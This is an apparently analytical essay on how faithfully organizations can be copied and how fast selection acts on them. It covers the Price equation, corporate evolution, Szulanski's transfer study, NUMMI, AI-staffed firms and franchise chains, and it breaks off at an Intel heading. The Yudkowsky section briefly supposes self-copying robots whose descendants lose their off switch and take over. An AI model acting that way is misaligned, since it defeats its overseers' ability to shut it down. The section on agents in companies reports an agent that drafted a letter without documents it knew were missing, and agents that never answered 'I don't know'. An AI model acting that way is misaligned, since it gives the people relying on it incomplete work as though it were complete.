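# Replication fidelity and selection speed in organizations staffed by AI systems

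## What selection among organizations needs, and why human staff slow it

Selection among organizations is the process by which some firms grow and multiply while others shrink or close, so that the traits of the successful ones become more common. Economists took the idea from evolutionary biology, but it does not fully fit business. Firms in the same trade differ widely in efficiency, and the differences last for years, yet the best firm hardly ever fills the trade with copies of itself. One explanation is that firms consist of people, and a company that can rent a second office in a week still cannot put the same staff in both.

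Replacing human staff with software would change this, at least in theory. In an AI-staffed organization, AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks over many steps) do most of the work and make most of the routine decisions. An agent's model and its configuration (the prompts, settings, tools and data around the model) are files, so whoever holds them can run a thousand copies of the agent. The economist Robin Hanson and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have both based forecasts on this possibility. How much it would matter depends on replication fidelity and selection speed. Replication fidelity is how closely a new unit (a worker, an outlet, a firm) resembles the one it came from in the traits that affect success. Selection speed is selection strength multiplied by the number of rounds of selection in a year. Selection strength is how much one round of success and failure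 changes the share of a trait in the population.

### Variation, selection and inheritance

Some road haulage firms load their lorries the evening before and others load at dawn, and that difference is variation. If the evening loaders get out ahead of the traffic, earn more per lorry and spend the money on new depots, success goes along with the practice, which is selection. Inheritance, the easiest of the three to overlook, requires the new depots to load in the evening too. If each new depot manager does whatever he did in his last job, the evening loaders get rich but haulage as a whole changes little.

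Economists have relied on selection since at least 1950, when Armen Alchian argued that they need not assume managers know their own costs and demand, because competition will select among whatever managers happen to do. In 1953 Milton Friedman went further, arguing that firms whose habits happen to maximize profit will prosper and expand while other firms lose resources, so economists may treat the survivors as if they had calculated how to maximize profit. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a 2017 special issue of *Strategy Science*, calls Alchian's argument the milder of the two, since he expected only relatively better firms to survive and Friedman expected the best. Friedman's argument also assumes that a firm keeps its habits as it expands, which is a large assumption about inheritance.

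### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published a formula that keeps selection and inheritance apart. For a population of units, numbered i, it reads:

W × ΔZ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ × Δzᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the trait of unit i, and Z is the average of all the zᵢ. For a practice that a unit either has or lacks, zᵢ is 1 or 0, so Z is the share of units that have it. We want to find ΔZ, the change in Z over one round. The fitness of unit i, wᵢ, is the number of units in the next round that descend from it, counting the unit itself if it survives. W is the average fitness.

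Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ), the covariance of fitness and trait, measures selection. It equals the average of the products wᵢ × zᵢ minus the product of the two averages, and it is positive when units with the practice grow faster than the rest. Δzᵢ is the average trait of unit i's descendants minus the trait of unit i itself, and E is the average over all the units at the start. The transmission term, E(wᵢ × Δzᵢ), measures how far descendants drift from their originals, with more weight on the units that leave more descendants. It is zero when every descendant is a faithful copy.

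The equation is an accounting identity that holds for genes, depots or anything else that has successors. It assumes nothing about causes, and the numbers to put into it have to come from elsewhere.

### A year in a population of depots

Suppose there are 1,000 depots. Half have a good practice and grow 10% a year, and the other half do not grow. No depot picks up the practice from a rival.

With perfect copying, 500 practising depots become 550 while the others stay at 500, so the practice's share rises by 2.4 percentage points to 52.4% (550 out of 1,050). The equation gives the same answer. Average fitness W is 1.05, the average of 1.1 and 1.0. The average of wᵢ × zᵢ is half of 1.1, or 0.55, and the product of the averages is 1.05 × 0.5, or 0.525. Subtracting the second from the first gives a covariance of 0.025, and dividing that by 1.05 gives 0.0238.

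If only 80% of the 50 new depots inherit the practice, 40 have it and 10 join the other group. The share with the practice rises 1.4 points, to 540 out of 1,050. In the equation, each depot that practises at the start leaves an average of 1.1 descendants, of which 1.08 practise and 0.02 don't. Only half of all depots practise at the start, so the average loss per depot is 0.01 and the transmission term is −0.01.

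Finally, if existing depots also lose the practice at 5% a year, because the manager who cared about evening loading retires or a busy season breaks the habit, another 25 drop it. That leaves 515 out of 1,050, or 49.0%. The share has fallen by about one point, even though the practice is as profitable as before and the depots that have it are still the only ones growing.

| Case | Covariance term | Transmission term | Depots with the practice | Change in share |
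|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copying | 0.025 | 0 | 550 of 1,050 | +2.4 points |
| 80% of new depots inherit it | 0.025 | −0.010 | 540 of 1,050 | +1.4 points |
| Existing depots also lose it at 5% a year | 0.025 | −0.035 | 515 of 1,050 | −1.0 points |

Poor copying slows the spread of a practice and also limits how far it can spread. When a share p of depots has the practice, the covariance term is 0.10 × p × (1 − p). Dividing by p gives the gain per practising depot, 0.10 × (1 − p), which shrinks as the practice spreads because fewer depots are left to outgrow. The loss per practising depot is the shortfall from bad copying, which stays constant. The gain and loss cancel when 1 − p equals the shortfall divided by 0.10. The practice therefore stops spreading at 80% of depots with a shortfall of 0.02, and at 30% with a shortfall of 0.07, the forgetful case.

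Even with perfect copying, a practice spreads slowly at this pace. The ratio of depots that use it to depots that don't grows by a tenth each year, so it takes 23 years to spread from half of all depots to nine tenths, and about 95 years to reach nine tenths from one depot in a thousand. If a round of growth took a week instead of a year, 23 rounds would take less than six months.

The depots in the example grow only because of the practice, but a real firm may double in size because its main rival burned down. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on its skill plus luck, where luck persists from one period to the next and is occasionally very large. Over time, the top results come increasingly from luck, and selection can end up working against the most skilled firms. The paper also reports calculations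 by Carroll and Harrison in which competition among organizations took a very long time to settle, and weaker strategies often survived if they had gained an early foothold. These effects are a reason to expect a small covariance even when copying is accurate.

### Yudkowsky's argument that corporations do not evolve

The writer on AI risk Eliezer Yudkowsky put the sceptical case in 2007. Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* is a reply to Perry Metzger, who had written that limited resources and competing actors able to pass on their characteristics are enough to produce selection pressure. Yudkowsky did not deny that there would be some. He wanted to know how much, and his answer was that evolution produces complex adaptations only when a long list of conditions holds:

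- things that replicate;
- substantial differences in their traits;
- substantial differences in how much they reproduce;
- a lasting correlation between traits and reproduction;
- faithful inheritance over long stretches of descent;
- frequent births that make up a good part of the breeding population;
- many rounds in which all of this stays true.

Corporations compete, vary, sometimes die and occasionally spin off new firms, but they pass on their traits poorly and have gone through few generations. Much of a corporation's character comes from its key officers, who cannot be copied. DNA replication makes about one error per hundred million bases per generation, which is accurate enough for a gene with a 3% advantage to spread through a population over 768 generations and for another gene that depends on it to arise afterwards. If a firm's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations,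 selection has at most those four generations in which to accumulate changes. Yudkowsky estimated that even with digital copying, corporations would have gone through no more than ten generations so far. That figure is a guess, but the argument holds even if it is ten times too low, since a hundred generations is still far short of 768.

Yudkowsky then asked where the complexity of firms comes from, measuring it in bits. Each bit halves the possibilities, so a round in which half the firms go bankrupt can supply at most one, and ten such rounds could pick out one design from about a thousand. The complex features of a corporation take hundreds of bits to specify. On his account, human designers supply nearly all of them through large changes planned in advance, and bankruptcy adds a handful. He compared firms with stars. Stars that explode young are less likely to be in the sky tonight, but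 nobody expects future stars to burn longer as a result, because stars don't copy one another.

This argument is persuasive for complex adaptations but less so for simple ones. One reader replied to Yudkowsky with the example of self-copying robots that have a built-in off switch. A single robot whose descendants lack a working switch could take over in one step of selection, with no new complexity. Evening loading is similar, because somebody has already designed it and selection only has to make it common. The essay also gives the Price equation with only its covariance term, and mentions in passing that a trait that is not straightforwardly heritable needs a correction. For firms, the correction can be larger than the covariance term, as it was for the forgetful depots.

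The essay also considers copying that is too exact. Suppose engineers encrypt a self-copying machine's building instructions so that one wrong bit scrambles all of them. Every working copy is then exact, so the machines hardly differ and the covariance is close to zero however fast they multiply. A thousand AI workers running from the same files would be in much the same position. Selection could act on them only to the extent that their configurations, or the firms around them, differed.

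### Gwern's version: variation and selection without replication

Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and that corporations have only the first two. If corporations could replicate, most of today's firms would be hyper-efficient descendants of a single ancestor from 50 years ago, and their own more efficient offspring would be replacing them. In practice, when a large company starts a new division, the division may lack whatever made the parent good. Gwern attributes this to corporations being "made of people", whereas anyone can copy a program such as the game-playing system AlphaZero indefinitely, and every copy will play as well as the original.

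The essay also argues that a corporation may fail to replicate itself even over time, keeping its name and buildings while its culture decays and its managers worry about how to stay ambitious. In the worked example, this decay is the 5% a year that existing depots lose, and it did more damage than the failure to pass the practice on to new ones. Gwern also judges that the average corporation appears little more efficient than its counterpart of 50 years ago, especially if gains from new technology are left out. That is hard to check, because good management practice often arrives along with new technology. The claim that firms do not replicate at all is probably too strong as well, but the argument requires only that they replicate badly, and how badly is a quantitative question.

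### Imitation, routines and business plans

Firms can copy one another instead of reproducing, but useful methods may spread slowly. A reader told Yudkowsky at the time that other corporations were likely to copy a successful idea. Another reader answered with the example of statistical quality control, which W. Edwards Deming and others spent half a century urging American manufacturers to adopt. He said few companies had adopted it even after a national quality award began in 1987. The first reader then weakened the claim from "is likely to be" copied to "conceivably could be".

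Imitation adds a positive amount to the transmission term of the Price equation. If 5% of the 500 depots without the practice adopted it each year, 25 more depots would have it than the 550 in the perfect-copying case, and the share would rise by 4.8 points instead of 2.4. This modest rate of imitation therefore raises the share by as much as a 10% growth advantage does. Imitation is also much faster than selection through the failure of firms.

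The firm may therefore have been the wrong thing to look at. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) described routines, an organization's settled ways of doing things, as playing the role of genes in the economy. Hodgson and Knudsen's *The Firm as an Interactor* (2004) refined this idea with a distinction from the philosophy of biology. A replicator, such as a gene, is what passes from one generation to the next. An interactor, such as an organism, deals with its environment as a single unit, and its success or failure determines which replicators spread. In their account, routines are the replicators and the firm is the interactor. A firm's routines can spread without the firm founding another. Its managers may build a second plant, its employees may leave for a competitor, consultants may take the routines to other firms, or a law may require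 everyone to adopt them.

Hodgson and Knudsen also distinguish two processes that both fit Price's general definition of selection. In subset selection, some members of a group remain and others are removed, as when a shopper picks apples from a stall. In successor selection, the favoured members leave copies. Yudkowsky's stars undergo only subset selection, as do firms if all that happens to them is bankruptcy, while routines undergo both kinds.

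This answers the claim that nothing in business replicates, but it does not show that routines replicate well. Hodgson and Knudsen rate routines far below genes for durability and accuracy, and they treat the existence of meaningful replication in the economy as an empirical question. Their account of how routines spread also explains why people copy them poorly. A cell copies the genetic code itself, whereas a person who picks up a colleague's habit sees only the behaviour and has to develop his own version of the habit from it. A routine is harder to copy than a single habit because it consists of many people's habits meshed together, with each person's actions cueing the next person's. Much of it is also tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. When someone leaves, the replacement has to learn that person's part in the routine. A firm that imports a routine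 must also fit it into its existing habits, and Michael Hannan and John Freeman's theory of structural inertia holds that organizations change their core features more slowly than their surroundings change. Even buying the other firm seldom helps, since routines rarely survive a merger intact.

Eric Beinhocker, in *The Origin of Wealth*, uses a different unit, the business plan, by which he means the general idea of how a business works, whether or not anyone has written it down. Plans spread more easily than routines because a rival can understand one from outside the company. They are also vaguer, so two managers trying to follow the same plan can build quite different companies.

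An AI agent's dispositions are stored in its files, so copying the files copies the dispositions, whereas a human clerk has to watch another clerk and guess. A routine that involves several agents can be copied in full if someone copies all of the agents and the instructions that connect them. Copying does not transfer anything outside the files, including customers, contracts, reputation and the habits of any remaining human staff.

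### Harré's equation for firms with AI agents

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, has written a version of the Price equation for organizations that employ both people and AI agents. He starts from a form with two levels, in which members belong to groups such as teams, divisions or whole firms. Selection between groups is the covariance of a group's fitness with its average performance, and selection within groups is the same covariance among the members of each group, averaged over the groups. He then splits the members by type:

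W × ΔΠ = [between groups] + [among people within groups] + [among AI agents within groups] + [cross terms]

Π is average performance, and each bracket is a covariance of fitness with performance. A person's fitness might show up in promotions, pay or control of a budget. An AI agent's fitness is how often the firm deploys it, how much computing power it gets and how often developers update it. The two cross terms are the covariance of people's fitness with the performance of the AI agents they work with, and the covariance of the agents' fitness with the people's performance. The first is positive if the most successful employees get the best systems, and negative if the most capable people rely on AI the least.

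A firm can promote a person into only one opening, but it can copy a successful AI agent into every opening across many departments at once. AI agents may also adapt faster. According to Harré, they adapt in milliseconds, while people take days or weeks and an institution's rules take months or years. If he is right, the agents inside a firm could go through many rounds of selection before the firm itself goes through one.

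The paper is theoretical and estimates none of the terms. Harré lists how to measure the cross terms with real company data among the open questions. The cross terms also do not follow from Price's algebra, which pairs each unit's fitness with its own trait, so the extended formula is better taken as a proposal about what to measure than as an identity. A more serious gap for anyone interested in fidelity is that Harré leaves out the full two-level equation's term for traits that change between a member and its successors, which amounts to assuming that members are copied perfectly. That may be nearly right for AI agents, at least until a developer updates the model or someone edits the prompt. For people, it leaves out the imperfect copying that Yudkowsky and Gwern complained about.

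### How much of a firm AI can staff in late 2026

All of this presupposes agents that can do a firm's work, and in late 2026 they can do a fair part of it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, assembled 240 projects, most of them real freelance jobs in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis, with a median of 11.5 hours of professional work each. Agents received the brief and input files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the model of that name, released in November 2026, against 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The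 best score therefore rose sixteenfold in 13 months. But the index leaves out jobs that involve dealing with the client or working in a team, and a firm needs a great deal of both. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the six met the standard the group sets for its employees. A firm that hands most of its work to agents today still has to hire people for the rest and train them one at a time.

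## Szulanski's study of moving best practice inside companies

Gabriel Szulanski, a management scholar then at the Wharton School, often found one unit of a large company performing twice as well as another that did comparable work, and occasionally ten times as well. In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) asked why the better practice so often stayed where it was, even though the company owned it, could order its units to cooperate, and had little need for secrecy between them. Stickiness is his word for the difficulty of moving a practice from one part of an organization to another.

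### The survey

Szulanski looked for companies already trying hard to spread their best practices. More than 60 showed interest and eight completed the study, including Chevron, Rank Xerox and the health-care group Kaiser Permanente. Each company listed transfers between units of equal standing, preferably ones that had been difficult. Szulanski excluded practices that one person could carry out alone. The practices included software development procedures, drawing standards and schemes in which staff appraise their bosses. For each transfer, he sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit receiving it and a third party. He got back 271, covering 122 transfers of 38 practices.

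Szulanski measured stickiness by how eventful each transfer had been, reasoning that people barely notice a transfer they know how to handle. He rejected cost as a measure because nobody knows what a troublesome transfer would have cost without the trouble. One score covered delays, overspending and disappointment with the result. Four more covered the stages of a transfer: before the decision, between the decision and first use, from first use to satisfactory performance, and the later period when the practice should become routine. One question about the third stage was whether the receiving unit had "spoon fed" the practice with hand-picked staff and materials.

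Szulanski also scored nine possible barriers, and related them to the five stickiness scores by canonical correlation. The method puts all the scores on a common scale and forms two weighted sums:

u = a₁S₁ + a₂S₂ + … + a₅S₅

v = b₁B₁ + b₂B₂ + … + b₉B₉

Each S is a stickiness score and each B is a barrier score. A computer finds the weights a and b that make the correlation between the weighted sums u and v as high as possible. The correlation reached 0.87, so the two sums share about 75% of their variance. A large b means that the barrier goes along with more stickiness when the other barriers stay the same.

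| Barrier | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | The receiving unit lacks the skills and background to use the practice | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity | Nobody can say exactly why the practice works | 0.34 |
| Arduous relationship | The two units are distant or communicate badly | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | The receiving unit sees little benefit in the work involved | 0.18 |
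| Barren context | The wider organization does little to support transfers | 0.10 |
| Unproven practice | There is little proof that the practice helps | 0.09 |
| Source not seen as reliable | The receiving unit doubts the unit it is learning from | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | The unit with the practice sees little benefit in sharing it | 0.05 |
| Recipient lacks retentive capacity | The receiving unit is bad at making new practices routine | −0.25 |

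### Is it a lack of motivation?

Managers mostly blamed motivation: jealousy between divisions, turf wars, and the "not invented here" attitude. The strategy scholar Michael Porter wrote in 1985 that business units would rarely look for know-how elsewhere in the firm, and that the units which had it would gain little by sharing. Szulanski's three most important barriers all concern knowledge. He counts a poor relationship between the units as one of them because the receiving unit learns through that relationship. If he is right, paying units to cooperate will not be enough, and a company would do better to train the receiving unit and bring the two units closer together.

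The negative weight surprised Szulanski because it meant that units that were good at making practices routine had more trouble adopting new ones. His explanation is that they were also good at holding on to the old practice, which they had to unlearn first.

The ranking of barriers is somewhat uncertain. Only 87 questionnaires were complete enough for the main analysis. When Szulanski dropped the score with the most missing answers, he could use 142, and the top three barriers kept their order while some of the others moved. The choice of companies is a bigger problem. All of them were keen on transfers, and Szulanski acknowledges that abandoned transfers seldom reached his lists. A survey of transfers misses units that refuse a practice outright, so motivation probably matters more than its weight suggests. The questions also overlap. The score for difficulty before the decision includes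 whether the source could easily explain its results, which is nearly the definition of causal ambiguity, so some of the correlation comes from measuring the same thing twice. The study is still good evidence that units which want a practice often fail to get it.

### Tacit knowledge

A unit can do something well without knowing why it works. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought this was normal and said that we know more than we can tell. One of his examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, along a curve whose sharpness depends on speed. Few cyclists could state that rule, and a beginner who memorized it would still fall off. People learn such skills by practising, often beside someone who already has them.

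In a company, tacit knowledge may also belong to a group, as when a night shift and a day shift have worked out what each will leave for the other. A manual contains only what its author noticed and could put into words. Szulanski's questions about causal ambiguity included whether useful manuals existed and whether they described precisely what people did. A rival who obtains the manuals still has to work out the unwritten knowledge or hire the people who have it.

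### General Motors at NUMMI

General Motors had far more to learn from than Toyota's manuals. In the early 1980s the two companies formed a joint venture, New United Motor Manufacturing Inc. (NUMMI), in a plant at Fremont, California, that GM had closed. The plant made nearly 8 million cars before production ended in 2010 (Isidore, 2010, *GM and Toyota's failed marriage*). Helper and Henderson (2014), in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, describe the old Fremont plant as one of GM's least productive, with unexcused absence often above 20% and a backlog of over 1,000 grievances. When NUMMI began production, 99% of its assembly workers had worked there for GM. NUMMI later matched Toyota's Japanese plants in productivity and quality.

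Toyota gave GM access to nearly everything, according to a first-hand account published by the Lean Enterprise Institute, and the first ten GM managers went to Toyota City in February 1984. But Helper and Henderson find that GM took more than two decades to imitate Toyota's practices consistently. They quote Jeffrey Liker, a consultant to GM, on a manager whose superiors told him to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make his own plant look the same. The manager knew at once that this was crazy, because photographs can't capture good relations between a union and its managers.

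Toyota's andon cord shows why those relations mattered. Any worker on the line can pull it to call for help with a defect and, if necessary, stop production, which can cost $10,000 a minute on a popular model. No rulebook can list every case that justifies a stop. Workers have to believe that nobody will punish them for an honest pull, and managers have to believe that workers won't pull the cord to get a rest. Helper and Henderson call this a relational contract, an agreement that rests on judgement and that both sides keep because they expect to go on dealing with each other. GM had a poor record of building this trust. In 1984 it told its workers it wanted teams and joint problem solving, but a leaked memo then suggested it meant to use the new union contract to cut jobs.

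GM's experience only partly supports Szulanski, because motivation mattered too. Senior managers spent the 1970s blaming low Japanese wages, and when a colleague came to explain NUMMI's methods, one plant manager asked them to leave. Helper and Henderson accept that such attitudes explain why GM was slow to see the problem, but doubt that they explain the long delay after its leaders were convinced. A former GM manager, also writing for the Lean Enterprise Institute, says the American plants "started getting serious" in 1994, ten years after that first visit. GM would probably have benefited from a few hundred copies of the people who made NUMMI work.

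### The nine barriers when the staff are AI agents

Suppose an insurer opens a second claims office and staffs it with copies of the AI agents in the first. An agent's skill is stored in its weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets), its prompts and its memory files, and the insurer can copy all three without understanding them. The second office therefore starts with the same absorptive capacity as the first, which removes the largest barrier Szulanski found, a lack of that capacity.

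Absorptive capacity, the recipient's ability to use new knowledge, becomes a problem again if the second office runs on a different model and receives only written instructions. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents with written procedures that people had prepared for 87 tasks. The procedures raised the pass rate by 16.6 percentage points on average, but the gain from the same procedures ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points across 18 combinations of model and supporting software.

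Models may also have trouble writing down their own methods. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of work on agent skills, agents that used procedures they had written themselves did 1.3 points worse than agents with none. More work on the procedures can fix this. In *Skill∞* (2026), agents passed 60.7% of the tasks with procedures improved by an automatic method, against 56.4% with human-written procedures and 45.5% with none. A company can avoid writing procedures down by copying the whole agent.

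Causal ambiguity becomes a much smaller obstacle for the same reason. Intel reproduced its chip factories down to small details so that it would not have to guess which details mattered, and copying files does the same with less effort. The problem returns when the copy has to differ from the original. If the second claims office serves customers in another language and its results drop, nobody may be able to tell which prompt or stored memory made the first office successful. Small differences in configuration can also make agents with the same model behave differently.

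An arduous relationship between the two offices no longer matters much once the files have moved, because the new agents don't need lessons from the old ones. They still need information that others hold, and they don't always ask for it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an agent that was drafting a legal fee letter and noticed that several documents were missing. It could have contacted three other agents, one of which held a missing commitment letter, but it contacted none of them and wrote the draft without the missing documents.

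A copied AI agent has no seniority to lose by sharing a method, so the motive to withhold it shifts to the people who own the agent's files and have a business to protect. Inside one company, the owner can order a copy, though any remaining human staff can still delay the transfer. Between companies, owners have more reason to guard a practice that a thief could copy in full than one that takes years to learn.

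Retentive capacity also differs for software. A company can delete an old configuration, so agents won't drift back to the old way during a busy month. If agents ran them, the depots that abandoned evening loading at a rate of 5% a year would keep it until somebody edited a prompt or the developer replaced the model.

The other three barriers mostly remain. Copying a practice a thousand times doesn't prove that it works, and if the first office did well by luck, the copies will need the same luck to match it. People may still doubt that the first office's results are genuine. The wider organization can also still be a barren setting for the practice, for instance if its IT department takes months to give new agents access to the systems they need.

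The second claims office must still obtain whatever the files leave out, such as customers, licences and its suppliers' trust. Staffing a car plant with machines would remove GM's quarrel with its assembly workers, but GM's suppliers also distrusted the company. In Helper's 1993 survey, they again felt that they could not rely on it.

### An assistant that learned from the best workers

An AI system can also spread skill among people. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. A supplier had built an assistant by training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on past chats and their outcomes, with extra weight on chats by top performers. The best workers did things that are hard to put in a manual, such as asking more questions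 before offering a solution. The assistant suggested replies during chats, which workers could use, edit or ignore.

Two trainers with other jobs had to introduce everyone to the assistant, so workers got access at different times over several months. The researchers could therefore compare how output changed after workers got the assistant with how it changed over the same months among workers still without it. Output rose by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3 resolved problems an hour. The least skilled fifth of workers gained 36%. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain in problems resolved per hour, solved a slightly smaller share of their chats, and got slightly lower customer ratings. New workers who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level that others took eight to ten months to reach.

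Managers chose who got access first, which could have inflated the results, but a small randomized pilot had similar results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a newer randomized experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, where support workers with an AI assistant also finished chats faster and got better ratings.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers. The chats fit this explanation, since low-skilled workers began to write more like high-skilled ones. Workers who had used the assistant for a few months also kept some of the skill when it crashed, handling chats faster than they had before they got it. Only those who had followed its suggestions closely showed this gain, and the estimates are noisy because crashes were rare.

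The experts' results suggest that copying has a downside. The experts followed the assistant's suggestions more and more over time, even though the quality of their chats slipped a little. Their chats are also training data for later versions of the assistant, so if the experts stop working out their own answers, it has less to learn from. The researchers did not see the assistant get worse during the study, which covered only its early use.

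### What the company never wrote down

That assistant could learn because the company had recorded its chats, but much company knowledge is never recorded. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) gives this as the reason some agents work in ideal cases but break down in real ones. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) identifies the missing knowledge as the exceptions, judgements and history of past repairs that staff know but the official procedure omits. *Hivemind* (2026) agrees with Szulanski that people mostly don't hide what they know. They are too busy to write it down, or seldom have the casual conversations in which it would come up.

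Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, tested agents on facts of this kind in a simulated company with 250 customers. One question was how large a service credit the company owed a customer, Dovewood Analytics. The contract record showed zero, but on a recorded call a salesperson had promised five percentage points for every month in which the customer had to open an urgent support ticket, up to a limit of 15. Four months qualified, so the right answer was the 15% limit.

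The best agent, which ran on Claude Fable 5.1, got 18 of 24 attempts right. GPT-6 Astra got at most 13, and the other four models no more than 6. Two of those four had correctly answered 22 and 25 of 27 ordinary questions about the same company, where a document or the question itself stated every rule. Agents did worst when several records looked alike and they had to work out which one the company relied on. They got two such questions right once in 72 attempts. The strongest agents searched less on these two than on the others and never gave "I don't know" as an answer.

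Real companies are probably harder in one respect. The researchers, who work at the software company Eon, made sure the evidence was always somewhere in the systems. In a real company, some facts may be known only to one person, such as the office manager, so an agent has to find that person and ask.

Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, tested that skill on 18 customer-service tasks with four OpenAI models. Agents that held all the tools themselves succeeded 83% of the time. When the same tools and knowledge were split among six simulated colleagues and the agent had to find out who could do what, success fell to 45%. In that setting the oldest model succeeded 13% of the time and the newest 65%, so this weakness may be shrinking. The simulated colleagues never referred the agent to anyone else, which a helpful person in a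 real office would do.

Most tests of AI leave this out. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, reviewed 522 prominent benchmarks and found that only 118 were described as including any organizational difficulty, such as scattered information or divided authority. In their example of what is missing, an employee has to work out colleagues' service dates after a merger. The arithmetic is trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and people who have left. The Remote Labor Index has the same gap, because each agent starts with its brief and input files.

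Undocumented knowledge is a different obstacle for a firm that copies itself than for one bringing in its first agents. An agent that learns of the promise to Dovewood can store it, and every copy in the firm will know it the same day, whereas each new human hire has to hear it from someone. But the promise is useless to a copy of the firm that serves other customers. That copy would start with the original's skills but would have to collect its own local facts. A firm with AI staff from the beginning may find this easier because it can log all its agents' messages to one another, though its customers and suppliers will still know a good deal that they haven't written down.

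## Copying a franchise outlet exactly or adapting it

A franchise chain licenses its name and methods to independent owners, who pay an initial fee and then a share of their sales. Each time the chain opens an outlet, it has to decide how closely to copy the existing ones. Most of the evidence supports close copying, at least for the first few years, even though the new owner knows the town and the head office doesn't.

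### Finding what works, then copying it

Winter and Szulanski (2001) argue in *Replication as Strategy* that a chain like McDonald's has to find its formula before repeating it, a step people tend to overlook. In their account, a chain begins with exploration, trying out ways of doing business and refining them. It then moves to exploitation, settling on one method and opening outlets in large numbers. By 2001, companies in more than 60 industries were growing this way, including hotels, tax advisers and cleaning firms.

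Ideally a chain would copy what Winter and Szulanski call the Arrow core, after the economist Kenneth Arrow. Friesl and Larty (2010), in *Replication of Routines and Capabilities*, describe it as knowledge of everything that makes the business succeed, including how each part affects results and which local conditions help or hurt. No company knows all of this, so it relies on a template, a working outlet that others can copy. Because of causal ambiguity, the company can't be sure which parts of the template matter, so the safe course is to copy all of it. Exact copying also makes faults easier to find, because when a new outlet does badly its staff can look for differences from the old one.

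*Replicating Organizational Knowledge* (Baden-Fuller and Winter, 2005) discusses an alternative to exact copying, in which a firm copies a practice by following general principles without consulting a working example. Somebody must understand the practice well enough to state those principles. Exact copying requires less understanding, but it delays improvements and may leave the new outlet poorly suited to its town. Winter and Szulanski called this conflict the replication dilemma, and D'Adderio (2014) compares it to the choice between exploration and exploitation.

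### Closures in an American chain

Winter, Szulanski and colleagues (2012), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, looked at whether outlets that departed from the template were more likely to close. *How to Replicate Success*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the figures from the version they presented at a 2007 conference. The chain they studied sold business services, office supplies and photocopying, mostly to people with small or home offices. The researchers followed nearly 2,500 American outlets that opened between 1991 and 2001. Of these, 111 closed during the period, after an average of 3.4 years and all within seven.

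The head office told owners which 12 products to sell and what share of revenue each should bring in, from 36% for the first down to 2% for the last. The researchers measured how far each outlet's sales departed from this mix, and adjusted for the outlet's size, past growth, changes of owner and nearby competitors. An outlet one standard deviation (roughly the typical difference between outlets) further from the recommended mix was twice as likely to close. The same was true of an outlet whose share of revenue from unlisted products was one standard deviation higher.

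Doubling a small risk of closing produces little selection, however. Suppose half the outlets keep to the mix, the other half are twice as likely to close, and 4.5% of all outlets close in a decade, about the proportion in the study. Then 3% of the first group and 6% of the second close, and the share that keeps to the mix rises from 50% to 50.8%. Any resemblance among a chain's outlets therefore comes almost entirely from the company copying them and continuing to check them, rather than from the odd ones going out of business.

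The researchers' explanation is that a small change in what an outlet sells can disrupt other parts of the business, such as hiring and training, and that owners can't tell which parts of the template matter. But the figures also fit other explanations. An owner who is already losing customers may start selling phone cards to pay the rent, in which case the outlet deviates because it is failing. Adjusting for past growth only partly addresses this, because owners often see trouble coming before it shows up in sales. A careless owner may both ignore the manual and run the shop badly. The sales mix can also change without any decision by the owner, for example if a law firm moves in next door and brings in its photocopying. The result for products off the list suggests that many owners did deviate on purpose, though it doesn't show why.

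The study also had no data on costs, so it could not show whether some adapted outlets made more profit than faithful ones. And any chain with 2,500 outlets already has a formula that works, so the study can't show what happens when owners depart from a bad formula.

Robert Jensen, one of the four researchers, used a different measure in a study of Mail Boxes Etc., a chain of postal and business service shops. BYU News' *When innovation hurts* describes the study, which covered 23 countries. In each, the company had sold someone the right to build a national network, along with a 52-week plan of 335 steps. Networks whose builders followed 33 more steps had 20 more shops after eight years. Builders who followed the whole plan had 163 more shops than the average builder, who followed about half of it. The steps came before most of the growth, so failure is less likely to have caused the deviation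 from the plan here. But 23 networks is a small sample, and a diligent builder might have done well with any plan. The two estimates also don't fit a straight line, since at 20 shops for every 33 steps, the full plan would add only about 100 shops.

### Intel's Copy Exactly

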